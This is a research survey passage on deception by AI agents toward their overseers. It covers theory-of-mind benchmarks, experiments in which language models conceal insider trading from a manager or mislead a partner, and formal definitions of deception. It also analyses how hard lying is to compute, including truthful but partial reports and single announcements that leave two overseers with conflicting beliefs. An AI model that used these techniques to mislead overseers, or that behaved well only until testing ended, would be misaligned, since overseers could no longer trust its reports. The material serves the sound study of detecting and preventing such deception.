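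A model's performance also depends on how researchers prompt it. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 chose to work in only 5% of rounds of the employee game and earned much less than people. It matched them when the prompt had it predict the employer's choice first. A model that fails a test like MindGames may likewise have abilities that the prompt didn't bring out.

*EnactToM* tests newer models in a setting closer to everyday teamwork. Its agents share household tasks but have private information and can send only a few messages. An AI coding agent writes each task from a goal in a formal planning language, and automated checks reject tasks that have no solution. One of these checks gives all the agents the private information in a trial run and rejects tasks they still fail, so that failures in the actual test reflect problems with information rather than with moving objects.

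On the hard tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3% of individual attempts but passed 44% of the tests in which it had to say what its teammates knew. o3 succeeded in 5% and passed 53%. In one failure, an agent knew which cabinet the team needed but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one.

This supports the distinction between describing beliefs and using them. However, the scores are low partly because the coding agent deliberately based the hard tasks mostly on examples that leading models had already failed. On the standard tasks, the gap was sometimes reversed, with Gemini-Flash completing 43% of attempts but passing only 28% of the belief tests. A team can also succeed without anyone forming the right belief, since the benchmark measures completion by physical results, such as whether an object is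 in the right place.

In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) had vision-language models, which process images and text, guide or mislead a partner. They gave one agent the location of a reward in one of two boxes. That agent could influence its partner through movement, gaze, facial expression and occasional answers to questions. After ten rounds, the box closer to the partner opened.

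Most of the models couldn't give consistent signals, and partners didn't reliably respond even to clear ones. A hybrid system with a separate component for representing its partner's beliefs could both guide and mislead that partner. The vision-language models had at most 15 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the most capable systems. They suggest that an explicit model of beliefs can be enough for deception, but not that it is necessary.

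Yan and colleagues also trained two of the models to imitate the hybrid system's moves. When the smaller model was supposed to mislead, its partner ended up at the wrong box in about 70% of trials, up from about 40% before training. Its signals did not become more coherent, so imitation had made it more misleading without giving it a recognisable strategy. Both models also became worse at helping.

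### Changing what the recipient knows

A system can also seem deceptive by chance. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs, it makes the trade and doesn't admit it. The program has no goal of misleading anyone, and nothing about the recipient affects what it does.

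To test whether a real model responds to the recipient's beliefs, Shkolnikov used a scenario in which a trading agent called Alpha receives secret news of a merger and trades on it. Alpha then has to say whether it had non-public information before the announcement. In one version, its manager Amy knows only what Alpha reports, while in the other she has already seen the secret message. The payoff is neutral in both versions, and Alpha can mislead her only in the first.

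The experiment used two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. It measured how strongly each model favoured the truthful and the false answer before random sampling selected one, since sampling can produce a false answer even when the model favours the truthful one.

The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy didn't already know. A fixed habit of denying inside information would not have produced this difference, so the result counts against the strongest version of the view that these systems mislead without sensitivity to what others know.

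However, the averages combine very different results for positively and negatively worded questions. Amy's ignorance raised the preference for concealment by 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when the question was worded positively, but by only 8 points and 1 point when it was worded negatively. An agent planning what Amy should believe would have the same reason to conceal the tip regardless of the question's wording. The models may instead have learned that people in stories tend to hide such things from those who don't know about them, although awkward wording could also confuse a model that does represent Amy's beliefs.

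Another result fits poorly with goal-directed planning. Telling the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns made them favour concealment more, even when concealment would forfeit the gains. Shkolnikov treats this finding as exploratory because the models hadn't reliably registered the payoffs.

A further experiment compared giving the models only a reason to hide the source of the trade with also spelling out a tactic, which was to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Spelling out the tactic increased the preference for concealment by another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The models were much more willing to follow a deceptive strategy they were given than to adopt one from the circumstances alone. They may still be able to devise one, though anything they did without instructions may have come from their training data.

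### The difficulty of attributing beliefs

In an epistemic planner, beliefs are part of a data structure that a programmer can inspect. Language models have no comparable record, so *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* says that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps us predict what it will do. If we know what an agent wants and how it acts, we can often infer what it believes. This works fairly well for animals because we can guess that they want food or safety. It is much harder for language models because researchers disagree about what the models want, if anything.

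A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then play in the garden. It may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit. The experiment with Amy applies a similar test to a language model by changing what the recipient knows.

With a language model, however, changing the scenario can change both what the recipient knows and what the model itself believes, or lead the model to treat the situation as fiction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives examples of both of these effects on the model. When Gemini's instructions said that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning. It didn't do this when it was instructed to pretend to be Qwen, so it may have accepted the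 false identity rather than lied about it.

In another test, Gemini played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. It described the agent's posture and tone of voice as if writing a story, and models given such roles almost always dropped them when told the role-play was over. When Alpha gives false answers, the model may likewise be writing what a dishonest trader would say without trying to mislead anyone.

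Asking a model afterwards what it believed doesn't solve the problem. Shkolnikov told models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later which one they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. Every run had reached that question with identical text, so no particular choice had existed before it. The models could keep a secret when they had one, since they put about 99.9% of their answer probability on the secret choice when the instructions specified it. A model's later account of why it misled someone may be as unreliable as its report of a choice it never made.

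A model's actions can be better evidence of its beliefs than its words. When a conversational model contradicts itself, we have to guess which statement it believes, but an agent that uses tools may act on one belief while stating another. Even then, a habit learned in training could explain both the action and the false report.

The right remedy for misleading behaviour depends on its cause. Developers can measure a habit such as flattery and train the model out of it, but a model that anticipates what its testers will conclude could behave well until the tests are over.

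## What makes a change of belief a deception

A system that has learned to flatter can leave its overseer with false beliefs, and a persuader in MindGames can win by choosing which truths to tell. Whether either counts as deception depends on the definition. The available tests mostly give the same result for plain lies but different results for true statements, silence and honest mistakes, which are hard to judge for an overseer who knows less than the agent.

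### Whether the statements are true

The simplest test is whether everything the agent says is true. The robot that falsely warns its supervisor Dave about a Wumpus near the swimming pool fails this test, and the robot that truthfully reports two piles of rubble passes.

But Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that even the truthful robot leaves Dave with misconceptions it knows about, because a minimal explanation corrects only the beliefs it must for the plan to look optimal. Later, Dave notices that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. The robot only then tells him that it couldn't get through there either. In the meantime, Dave could have based other decisions on a map that the robot knew was wrong.

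The test also misses deception through actions. For example, the robot might climb over the rubble along the route Dave expects when its real goal is to sit by the pool. Dave is wrong about the robot's goal, but the robot has made no statement to check.

True statements can also mislead by what they suggest. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, gives the example of a politician who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under a plan that will raise everyone's. Owain Evans and colleagues suggest handling such cases by asking follow-up questions, such as whether an impartial auditor would find the last statement misleading. Tarsney replies that people often can't ask, or don't think of the right question, and that a capable system might discourage them from asking by building unwarranted trust. The suggestion suits oversight better than advertising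 because an overseer can usually ask, though they still have to know when to do so.

The truth of a statement can depend on when one checks it. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) studies false statements that become true when someone announces them. Suppose a coin lies tails up, the overseer has no opinion about it, and the agent says, "The coin lies heads up, or you believe it does." Both halves are false. The overseer knows that the second half is false and concludes that the coin lies heads up. This false belief makes the second half true, and therefore the whole statement. A program that checked statements against the facts would have to use the facts from before the agent spoke.

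### What the speaker believes and intends

Philosophers usually define lying by the speaker's state of mind. Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that every reasonable definition of lying requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, or at least not to believe that it is true. An agent that reports a blocked corridor as clear because a faulty sensor led it to believe so is therefore mistaken rather than lying, and we can't tell the two apart by checking only whether the report is true.

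This requirement depends on what counts as a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* draws on a 1977 account by Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan. A speaker makes a statement by using an expression, intending others to believe that the speaker means it in one of its standard senses. Silence is therefore not a lie unless it is a signal agreed in advance. The "lies of omission" that Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe can still be lies in this sense, because they are false denials.

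Definitions of lying don't cover the robot by the pool, which makes no false statement, or the double bluff, in which a speaker who expects to be disbelieved misleads by telling the truth. Chisholm and Feehan treated deception as broader than lying. According to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, their account includes keeping someone from acquiring a true belief and allowing someone to keep a false one. Chiaki Sakama and Martin Caminada turned this account into a logic with one operator for bringing something about and another for letting it be the case. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) praises the range of cases this logic covers, but objects that it has no condition about the evidence a deceiver uses.

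Many logics of lying omit intention. Ågotnes and colleagues note that logics with only belief operators can't represent a liar's aim of making someone believe something. Their own logic doesn't represent the speaker, so any false announcement counts as a lie, even an honest mistake.

In an epistemic planner, the closest thing to an intention is the goal. An agent might peek at the coin while the overseer happens to be looking away, or it might distract the overseer to keep them unaware of the peek. Both plans end in the same epistemic state, so a test based only on that state can't tell them apart. A definition based on intention can count only the second plan as deception, as long as the definition covers keeping someone from a true belief.

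Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, define deception as intending to make someone believe something the deceiver believes is false, to achieve a further goal. They also require the deceiver to have a model of the other's mind, because otherwise it couldn't have worked out what the other would infer. On this definition, a system that misleads people out of habit doesn't deceive them. It would then be false by definition that systems can deceive without planning over beliefs, but an overseer misled by such a system would be just as misinformed.

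Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, keeps this structure but does not require human-like beliefs and desires. A system needs only two kinds of internal state that can vary separately and that together produce behaviour suited to bringing about the "desired" result if the "believed" fact is true. A thermostat qualifies, with its measured and target temperatures. To deceive strategically, however, a system must also represent what someone else believes, desire that they believe something false (or not believe the truth), and act as it does because it expects this to bring about that result. A thermostat can't do this, and neither can a model that agrees with users only because training penalised disagreement.

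### Deception in causal games

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues avoid the question of what goes on inside a system by reading beliefs and intentions off its behaviour. Their definition, from 2023, uses structural causal games. These are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

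1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) explains that this definition replaces belief as a mental state with "acceptance", which one can test by changing what the agent observes. If the agent would act the same way in both cases, its behaviour doesn't reveal a belief.

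An agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To check this, suppose the outcome were certain to happen anyway. If the other policy would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target who sees this decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 points by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating.

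When a weak signaller defends, the target believes that the signaller is strong, since it holds back but would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The signaller defends to prevent an attack. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would rather retreat and get 3 points. The signaller also doesn't believe that it is strong, so all three conditions for deception hold, even though nobody has said anything.

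The third condition holds here because the signaller defends whatever its type, so its behaviour reveals no belief about its type. Starace and colleagues reword this condition for algorithms, requiring that the algorithm would behave differently if φ were true. A weak signaller would fail this version because a strong one also defends, so the rewording would exclude the standard example.

The definition handles two cases where the truth test fails. If the robot by the pool had been certain that Dave wouldn't interfere, it could have taken its own best route, so it took the expected route over rubble to keep him from interfering. The definition also ignores harmless misconceptions. The commander in the building search wrongly thinks a door is locked, but would approve the same route knowing that it was open, so the mistake doesn't affect the decision.

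However, the conditions don't require S to have caused the false belief, or even to know about it. Suppose Dave wrongly thinks that the pool is empty, and would call off the trip if he knew it was full. The robot has no information about this, and truthfully explains the rubble to get his approval. Dave decides as the robot intended, his decision depends on a false belief, and the robot doesn't share that belief. The robot therefore meets the conditions for deceiving him, although it has been completely open.

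Definitions of intention can also give wrong results. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) discusses an algorithm that gets a user to watch something. The best outcome for the algorithm is that the user falls asleep, but it can't influence whether that happens. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner ties intention to the best possible outcome, so it implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only in cases where the user falls asleep.

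### Influence, persuasion and deception

Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, propose a logic that distinguishes several ways of changing someone's choice. Its main building block is the idea that an agent knowingly brings something about. This means that the agent's action guarantees the result whatever others do, that the result wasn't inevitable, and that the agent knows this. For agents i and j:

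- i influences j if i knowingly brings it about that j, if rational, will bring about some result;
- i persuades j of φ if i knowingly brings it about that j will believe φ;
- i deceives j about φ if i persuades j of φ while believing that φ will be false.

In one example, a bot tells John that a painkiller isn't addictive, although it knows that it is. John buys the drug, so the bot has influenced him through deception. John's wife Ann then removes the pills, which influences him by taking away an option, without changing what he believes about the drug. The logic also distinguishes malevolent deception, where the deceiver expects the false belief to be bad for the deceived agent, from benevolent deception, where the deceiver expects it to be good for that agent. A robot's white lie about a blocked door could be benevolent deception.

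Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separately model deception by telling the truth. If the agent believes what it says, their logic classifies this as persuasion, whatever the motive. Another weakness is that their definition of deception requires the agent to know that the listener will believe the lie. An agent that only thinks its lie will probably work therefore doesn't deceive the listener in this sense, even if the lie succeeds.

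Definitions of manipulation try to cover true statements as well as false ones, but they disagree about how manipulation relates to deception. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making, and deception as manipulation that works through false beliefs. Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025), in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, define manipulation as requiring a change of belief, concealment and intent, but not falsehoods. They apply this definition to a real conversation in which a chatbot called a man's plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II "very wise".

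In this formalism, intending that someone will believe p amounts to believing that they will, so any planner that expects its explanation to succeed meets the intention condition. Concealment means that a chain of arguments links a statement to a conclusion, and the listener accepts each link without directly connecting the statement to the conclusion. An honest explanation with several steps can also have this form, so these conditions don't reliably separate manipulation from explanation.

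### What the overseer would decide with more information

Tarsney defines deception by its effect on the listener instead of the speaker's state of mind, arguing that a system that persuades its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whatever it believes. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the available relevant information and had enough time to think. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move the listener's choice away from the one they would endorse under those conditions.

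Suppose an overseer thinks a plan has a 50% chance of being safe, and would put the chance at 70% after a full review. A report that raises the overseer's estimate to 65% isn't deceptive, but one that raises it to 95% is, because it leaves the overseer further from 70% than before.

Tarsney deliberately judges deception against what people would conclude after seeing the evidence, rather than against the truth. A system that aimed only to make people's beliefs correct might hide real evidence of vaccine side effects so that people would rightly conclude that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney would count this as deceptive if it moved people away from what they would conclude after seeing the evidence.

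There is some evidence that people judge deception by its effects. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue* asked 20 people to rate 60 conversations between language models and compared the ratings with five automatic measures. The share of false statements had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings. A measure called belief misalignment did best, at 0.79. If φ is the list of true facts, b₀ and bₙ are the listener's beliefs before and after the speaker's n statements, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the differences across facts, this measure is

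(‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁) / n.

The size of the change in belief, regardless of direction, did almost as well, at 0.74. With so few conversations, that difference may be due to chance. The formula also gives a score of zero if the speaker leaves a misconception unchanged. Tarsney's definition of a deceptive statement doesn't cover such cases either, although the definition of a manipulative one can.

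The clearest objection to Tarsney's definition is that it counts honest mistakes as deception. Thormann imagines a language model that has learned from internet forums the false claim that Unicode has a seahorse emoji. The model repeats the claim to a user and links to a forum post as evidence. The user would have rejected the claim after seeing all the information, so the statement meets the definition, even though the model has only passed on its own mistake. *AI Deception* (2025) counts an effect only if the listener's response benefits the system, but this would still include a mistake that earned the model good ratings.

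Recent grading rules differ on the same point. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, counts a misrepresentation as material if correcting it would plausibly change the user's understanding, reliance or decision. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) looks for an attempt to mislead, so it counts withholding information as deceptive only if there is evidence that the model was trying to create or preserve a false impression.

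Tarsney's definition has a more serious limitation for oversight, because "available" information means information available to humanity as a whole, such as public records. If only the agent has seen a fact, the overseer wouldn't learn it under semi-ideal conditions, so hiding it wouldn't count as misleading. Applying the test to a supervised agent requires adding the agent's own observations to the information the overseer receives under those conditions.

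### One report under all five tests

Suppose Dave has to approve the robot's route to the pool through the pump room. The robot reports the two piles of rubble that block the direct routes. It has also seen that the pump-room floor may give way, but it doesn't mention this, and Dave's blueprint shows a sound floor. The weak floor doesn't make the route longer, so the route is still optimal in the robot's model, and the report is a minimal explanation. Dave approves the plan, but would have refused if he had known about the floor.

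The definition by Ward and colleagues requires comparing the robot's report with others it could have made. Suppose the robot gains 10 points for approval and loses 1 for each statement it makes.

| Report | Dave's decision | Robot's points | Points if approval were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | refuses | 0 | 10 |
| Rubble only | approves | 8 | 8 |
| Rubble and floor | refuses | −3 | 7 |

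If approval were certain, the robot would do better to say nothing than to give the partial report. Compared with silence, then, it gave the report to get approval, and it meets all three conditions for deception. But even with approval certain, the full report would be one point worse than the partial one. Compared with the full report, the robot doesn't count as intending the approval, although leaving out the floor gained it 11 points, 10 of them from the approval. If statements carried no penalty, the two reports would be equally good once approval was certain, and the robot would count as intending the approval. The result therefore depends on the policy chosen for comparison and on a trivial penalty.

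For Bonnet and colleagues, whether the robot deceives Dave depends on which belief is considered. The robot believes what it says about the rubble, so this is persuasion. But their definition of persuasion also includes keeping a belief in place. By choosing the partial report, the robot knowingly ensures that Dave will go on believing the floor is sound, which the robot believes is false. This is deception, unless someone else could tell Dave about the floor at the same moment, because then the robot's choice would not guarantee that he keeps that belief.

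The report isn't deceptive about the floor by Tarsney's definitions, because it doesn't change what Dave believes about the floor. But Dave would have refused the plan without the report, and he would also refuse it if he had full information. The report therefore moved his choice away from the one he would endorse, even if the robot was only trying to be brief.

| Test | Verdict on the partial report | What the verdict depends on |
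|---|---|---|
| Truth of the statements | not deceptive | only what the robot said |
| Speaker's belief and intention | not a lie, but deceptive if the robot meant Dave to go on believing the floor was sound | the robot's aim |
| Causal games (Ward and colleagues) | deceptive compared with silence, but not compared with a full report if statements have a cost | the policy chosen for comparison |
| Logic of influence (Bonnet and colleagues) | persuasion about the rubble, deception about the floor | whether anyone else could tell Dave |
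| Overseer's later judgement (Tarsney) | manipulative | whether the information includes what only the robot saw |

### Which tests a planner could enforce

A planner can enforce the truth test and the ban on lying by making the agent's belief in a statement a precondition of saying it, as Shvo and colleagues do. This requires access to the agent's beliefs but not its goals. The precondition would allow the partial report.

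A planner that represents nested beliefs could also enforce a version of the test by Bonnet and colleagues. It would reject any plan that ends with

BₐBₒφ ∧ Bₐ¬φ,

where the agent believes that the overseer believes φ and also believes that φ is false, if another available plan would have avoided this. This is a condition on beliefs of depth 2, so it doesn't require access to the agent's goals either. Applied to every φ, it would force the robot to correct every misconception it could, including the commander's harmless one about the locked door. To keep explanations short, the planner could apply the condition only to beliefs that would change the overseer's decision, much as *ASSERT* does with materiality.

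The test of later judgement requires more of the planner, which would have to predict what the overseer would choose after the explanation and compare that with their choice after every true correction. A minimally monotonic explanation comes close, since it ensures that the plan will still look optimal whatever further corrections the overseer hears. But the pump-room route is optimal in the robot's model despite the weak floor, and Dave would still refuse it. The planner therefore needs a model of what the overseer wants. It also needs access to the agent's goals, because a fully informed Dave would know that the robot was going to the pool to relax.

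Applying the definition by Ward and colleagues requires knowing the agent's payoffs and the alternatives it could have chosen. Sahbane and colleagues knew both because they designed the games. They tested a method called shielding, which checks each new policy for deception during training and keeps the last safe one if the check fails. In the war game, the signaller learned the best honest policy. In a second game, the signaller told another player which of three numbers to bet on, and in a tenth of rounds it could gain more by naming the wrong one. With shielding, it learned to name the right number every time.

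The games were very small, with a single step and a target whose policy was fixed. The check covered every possible situation, which may be infeasible in larger problems, and the method needs a safe policy to start from. For a trained language model, nobody has a list of payoffs to give the checker.

The other method they tested, path-specific objectives, doesn't require identifying deception. It trains the agent as if its actions had no influence on the other player's decision. This also produced honest behaviour in the war game. In the second game the agent learned nothing, because the only way to earn points was to influence the other player. An agent trained this way would have no incentive to deceive its overseer or to explain anything to it.

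## Whether misleading is harder to compute than explaining

If misleading an overseer took far more computation than explaining a plan to them, an agent with limited time would have a practical reason to be honest. Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that, in model reconciliation, an agent always needs much less computation to be truthful than to make up a lie. They reason that the truth gives the search a target, since a truthful explanation can only move the overseer's mental model towards the agent's own, while a lie can move it anywhere.

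### Truth as a target

Each elementary statement in a model counts as one parameter. Suppose the agent's model has 20 parameters and the mental model has 18, with 16 shared and 6 that appear in only one of the two. A truthful explanation can correct any subset of the 6 differences, so there are 2⁶ = 64 candidates.

For lies, Chakraborti and Kambhampati give an upper bound of 2 to the power of the two models' combined size, which here is 2³⁸, or about 275 billion. This bound counts the 16 shared parameters twice. The 22 distinct parameters can form only 2²², or about 4.2 million, different models. Lies of omission only remove parameters from the mental model, which leaves 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, candidates, still far more than 64.

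But an agent doesn't have to examine every candidate. It can try small changes first and stop as soon as its plan looks optimal. A single false statement, such as the robot telling Dave there is no door to the pool, might work when the shortest true explanation needs two corrections.

- The truthful search tests the unchanged mental model, then 6 single corrections, then 15 pairs. It needs at most 22 tests.
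- The search that allows lies tests the unchanged mental model, then each way of adding or removing one of the 22 parameters. It needs at most 23 tests.

In general, a search that can change n parameters and needs s changes takes at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, s)

tests, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parameters out of n. If the truth needed three corrections, the truthful search could take 42 tests, and the search for a one-part lie would still take at most 23. If the lie needed two parts, finding it could take 254. The cost therefore depends on how short the shortest successful lie is, as well as on how many lies there are. An agent willing to lie can also try all 64 truthful candidates first, so looking for a lie never has to delay it much in finding a true explanation.

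### The price of brevity

Each test takes a lot of computation, because a planner must show that no shorter plan exists in the changed model. *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) describes this as the main computational challenge and notes that most methods still use blind search. One of its alternatives turns the task into a contest between two planners. A leader chooses the corrections and carries out the agent's plan, and a follower tries to find a shorter plan or show that the agent's plan fails. The follower's job is the same whether the leader's corrections are true or false.

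To compare such problems, computer scientists group them into complexity classes according to how much time or memory they need in the worst case as the input grows. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Five classes matter here, and each contains the ones listed before it:

- **NP:** if the answer is yes, there is a short solution that a computer can check in polynomial time.
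- **Σᵖ₂:** there is again a short solution, but checking it means ruling out every possible objection, and there may be exponentially many of these.
- **PSPACE:** a polynomial amount of memory is enough, though the computation may take exponential time.
- **EXPTIME:** exponential time is enough.
- **NEXPTIME:** as in NP, there is a solution to check, but both the solution and the check may be exponentially long.

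A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

*On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) proves that deciding whether a truthful explanation with exactly k corrections exists is Σᵖ₂-complete. A set of corrections fails as an explanation if, once they are made, a sequence of actions shorter than the plan would reach the goal. The plan is part of the input, which limits the length of the sequences to check. This keeps the problem in Σᵖ₂, whereas classical planning, where plans can be exponentially long, is PSPACE-complete.

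Allowing lies doesn't move the problem to a higher complexity class. The proof that the problem is in Σᵖ₂ requires a list of permitted changes, and this list stays polynomial in length even if it includes every false change that the same facts and actions can express. Lies that introduce new things, such as a Wumpus, make the list longer, but the agent can keep it manageable by considering only a few invented things.

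Honesty does have one computational advantage. Disclosing every difference between the models always explains the plan, and Sreedharan and colleagues point out that listing these differences takes only time proportional to the size of the models. Finding a truthful explanation is therefore hard only when it has to be short.

An agent defending a bad plan can't fall back on full disclosure, since that would expose the plan. Some kinds of lie may also be unavailable. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that a lie of omission works only for certain mental models, such as when an overseer knows just enough about the Fetch robot to think its plan lacks a step. A lie may also stop working when the overseer learns more. If Dave later sees the door that the robot said didn't exist, the robot needs a new story that fits what he has seen, while an honest robot can always finish its explanation by disclosing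 the rest.

Overseers can make honest explanations easier to compute by accepting long ones, but they then have to read many irrelevant details. Accepting long explanations doesn't make lying any harder to compute for an agent that chooses to keep its explanations short.

### One announcement, two beliefs

An agent may have several overseers who all hear the same reports. Hunter, Schwarzentruber and Tsang (2017), in *Belief Manipulation Through Propositional Announcements*, ask when a single public statement can give each listener the belief that the speaker wants them to have. Listener i has initial beliefs Kᵢ and a rule ∗ᵢ for revising them, and the speaker wants this listener to believe ψᵢ. The propositional announcement problem is to decide whether there is a consistent formula φ such that

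Kᵢ ∗ᵢ φ implies ψᵢ for every listener i.

The announcement φ may be false. All the formulas concern facts, so the problem involves no beliefs about beliefs.

Listeners in this model always believe what they hear, as long as it is consistent. With one listener, the speaker can simply announce ψ, the claim it wants the listener to believe. This also works with several listeners if the claims the speaker wants them to believe can all be true together. The problem becomes difficult only when those claims contradict each other.

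*How Hard to Tell?* (Eiter, Hunter and Schwarzentruber, 2021) gives an example in which a controller directs two robots that herd sheep. One sheep has strayed, and the controller wants robot 1 to retrieve it while robot 2 corners the others. Let c stand for "the sheep must be cornered" and r for "there is a stray to retrieve". Robot 1 believes ¬c ∨ r, so if it learns c, it will conclude that there is a stray. Robot 2 believes ¬c ∨ ¬r, so it will conclude that there is no stray. When the controller announces c, robot 1 goes after the stray and robot 2 corners the other sheep.

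The robots now have contradictory beliefs about r, so one of them must be wrong, even if the announcement is true. In this case robot 2 is wrong, because a sheep has strayed. The controller is only coordinating its robots, but an agent could mislead its overseers in the same way. Suppose a security reviewer assumes that any installed update has passed testing, while a manager assumes that testing comes after installation. If the agent truthfully tells both that it has installed an update, the reviewer will believe the update has been tested and the manager will believe it hasn't. A ban on false statements would allow this announcement, but the overseers could discover the problem by comparing their conclusions.

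How hard it is to find such announcements depends on how the listeners revise their beliefs. Under a rule introduced by Mukesh Dalal, listeners who hear φ consider possible only the φ-worlds that are closest to their old beliefs. The distance is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to make the world fit those beliefs. For the herding robots, the distances are:

| World | Distance from robot 1's beliefs | Distance from robot 2's beliefs |
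|---|---|---|
| corner, stray | 0 | 1 |
| corner, no stray | 1 | 0 |
| don't corner, stray | 0 | 0 |
| don't corner, no stray | 0 | 0 |

Eiter and colleagues describe a procedure for finding the vaguest announcement that works. It starts with all the worlds and removes any that conflicts with a listener's goal, unless a remaining world that satisfies the goal is closer to that listener's beliefs. It removes the third world because robot 2 would consider it possible, and in it the sheep don't need cornering. It removes the fourth because robot 1 would consider it possible, and in it there is no stray. It keeps the first two because each robot finds the one that suits its goal closer than the other. Both of these worlds share c, so the controller should announce c. A more specific announcement would fail because it would settle whether there is a stray, and the plan relies on each robot filling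 that in from its own beliefs.

With Dalal's rule, the announcement problem is Σᵖ₂-complete, like the problem of finding a short truthful explanation. Permitting false announcements therefore doesn't by itself put a problem in a higher class, though the two problems are too different for this to prove that lying and explaining are equally hard. A solution needs at most one world per listener. An algorithm can guess these worlds and check that, for each listener, every guessed world that conflicts with the goal is farther from the listener's beliefs than the world chosen for that listener. If the input describes each listener's beliefs as a list of alternatives, distances are easy to compute and the problem becomes NP-complete.

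If the announcement must be true, this algorithm also has to include the actual world in the announcement, but the check stays the same, so the problem remains in Σᵖ₂.

Matthew Ginsberg's rule makes the problem much harder. Under this rule, listeners keep a set of their separate beliefs that fits the new information and can't include any more of them without contradicting it. If several sets qualify, listeners consider all of them possible. Suppose an overseer believes that doors A, B and C are all open, then hears that either A is the only closed door or A is the only open one. Under Dalal's rule, the overseer concludes that only A is closed, because this changes one fact instead of two. Under Ginsberg's rule, the overseer could keep the beliefs about B and C or keep the belief about A. Both sets qualify, so the overseer remains unsure which doors are open.

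Because some worlds are now incomparable, one world per listener may no longer be enough. A world added to satisfy one listener's goal may conflict with another listener's goal, which requires a further world, and so on. Eiter and colleagues proved that the problem is EXPTIME-complete with Ginsberg's rule, or PSPACE-complete if there are only two listeners. How overseers revise their beliefs therefore affects the difficulty more than whether the agent must tell the truth.

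Hunter and colleagues compare their problem with similar ones in logics that include nested beliefs. The general version is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, and a much more restricted version is NEXPTIME-complete. Both allow only truthful announcements. The version without nested beliefs is easier even though it permits lies, which suggests that nesting is the main reason these problems are hard. Hunter and colleagues also built a tool, AnnB, that controls simulated robots by computing which announcement will make each one act as required.

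### Where planning becomes undecidable

Nested beliefs cause the same difficulty in epistemic planning. The plan existence problem is to decide whether any sequence of the available actions leads from the initial epistemic state to the goal. Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that this problem is undecidable. They constructed planning problems with three agents that simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A plan exists exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a machine halts.

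Their construction needed fact-changing actions to represent writing on the machine's tape. Aucher and Bolander showed in 2013 that two agents and actions that change only beliefs are enough to make the problem undecidable. They simulated a simpler machine with two counters, representing each number by the length of a chain of worlds. The actions lengthen or shorten these chains as the machine's instructions require. The proof also works if the agents have knowledge rather than fallible beliefs, so the problem is undecidable even without false beliefs.

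Researchers then looked for restrictions that would make the problem decidable. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) groups this work by whether it restricts the form of the actions, restricts the epistemic models, or changes the underlying logic. Much of the work on the form of actions limits the modal depth of their preconditions. Preconditions of depth 0 concern only facts, while those of depth 1 can also mention what someone believes about the facts. The table shows the results for two or more agents when any changes to facts depend only on other facts.

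| Maximum depth of preconditions | Can actions change facts? | Plan existence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | decidable (PSPACE-complete) |
| 0 | yes | decidable |
| 1 | no | undecidable |
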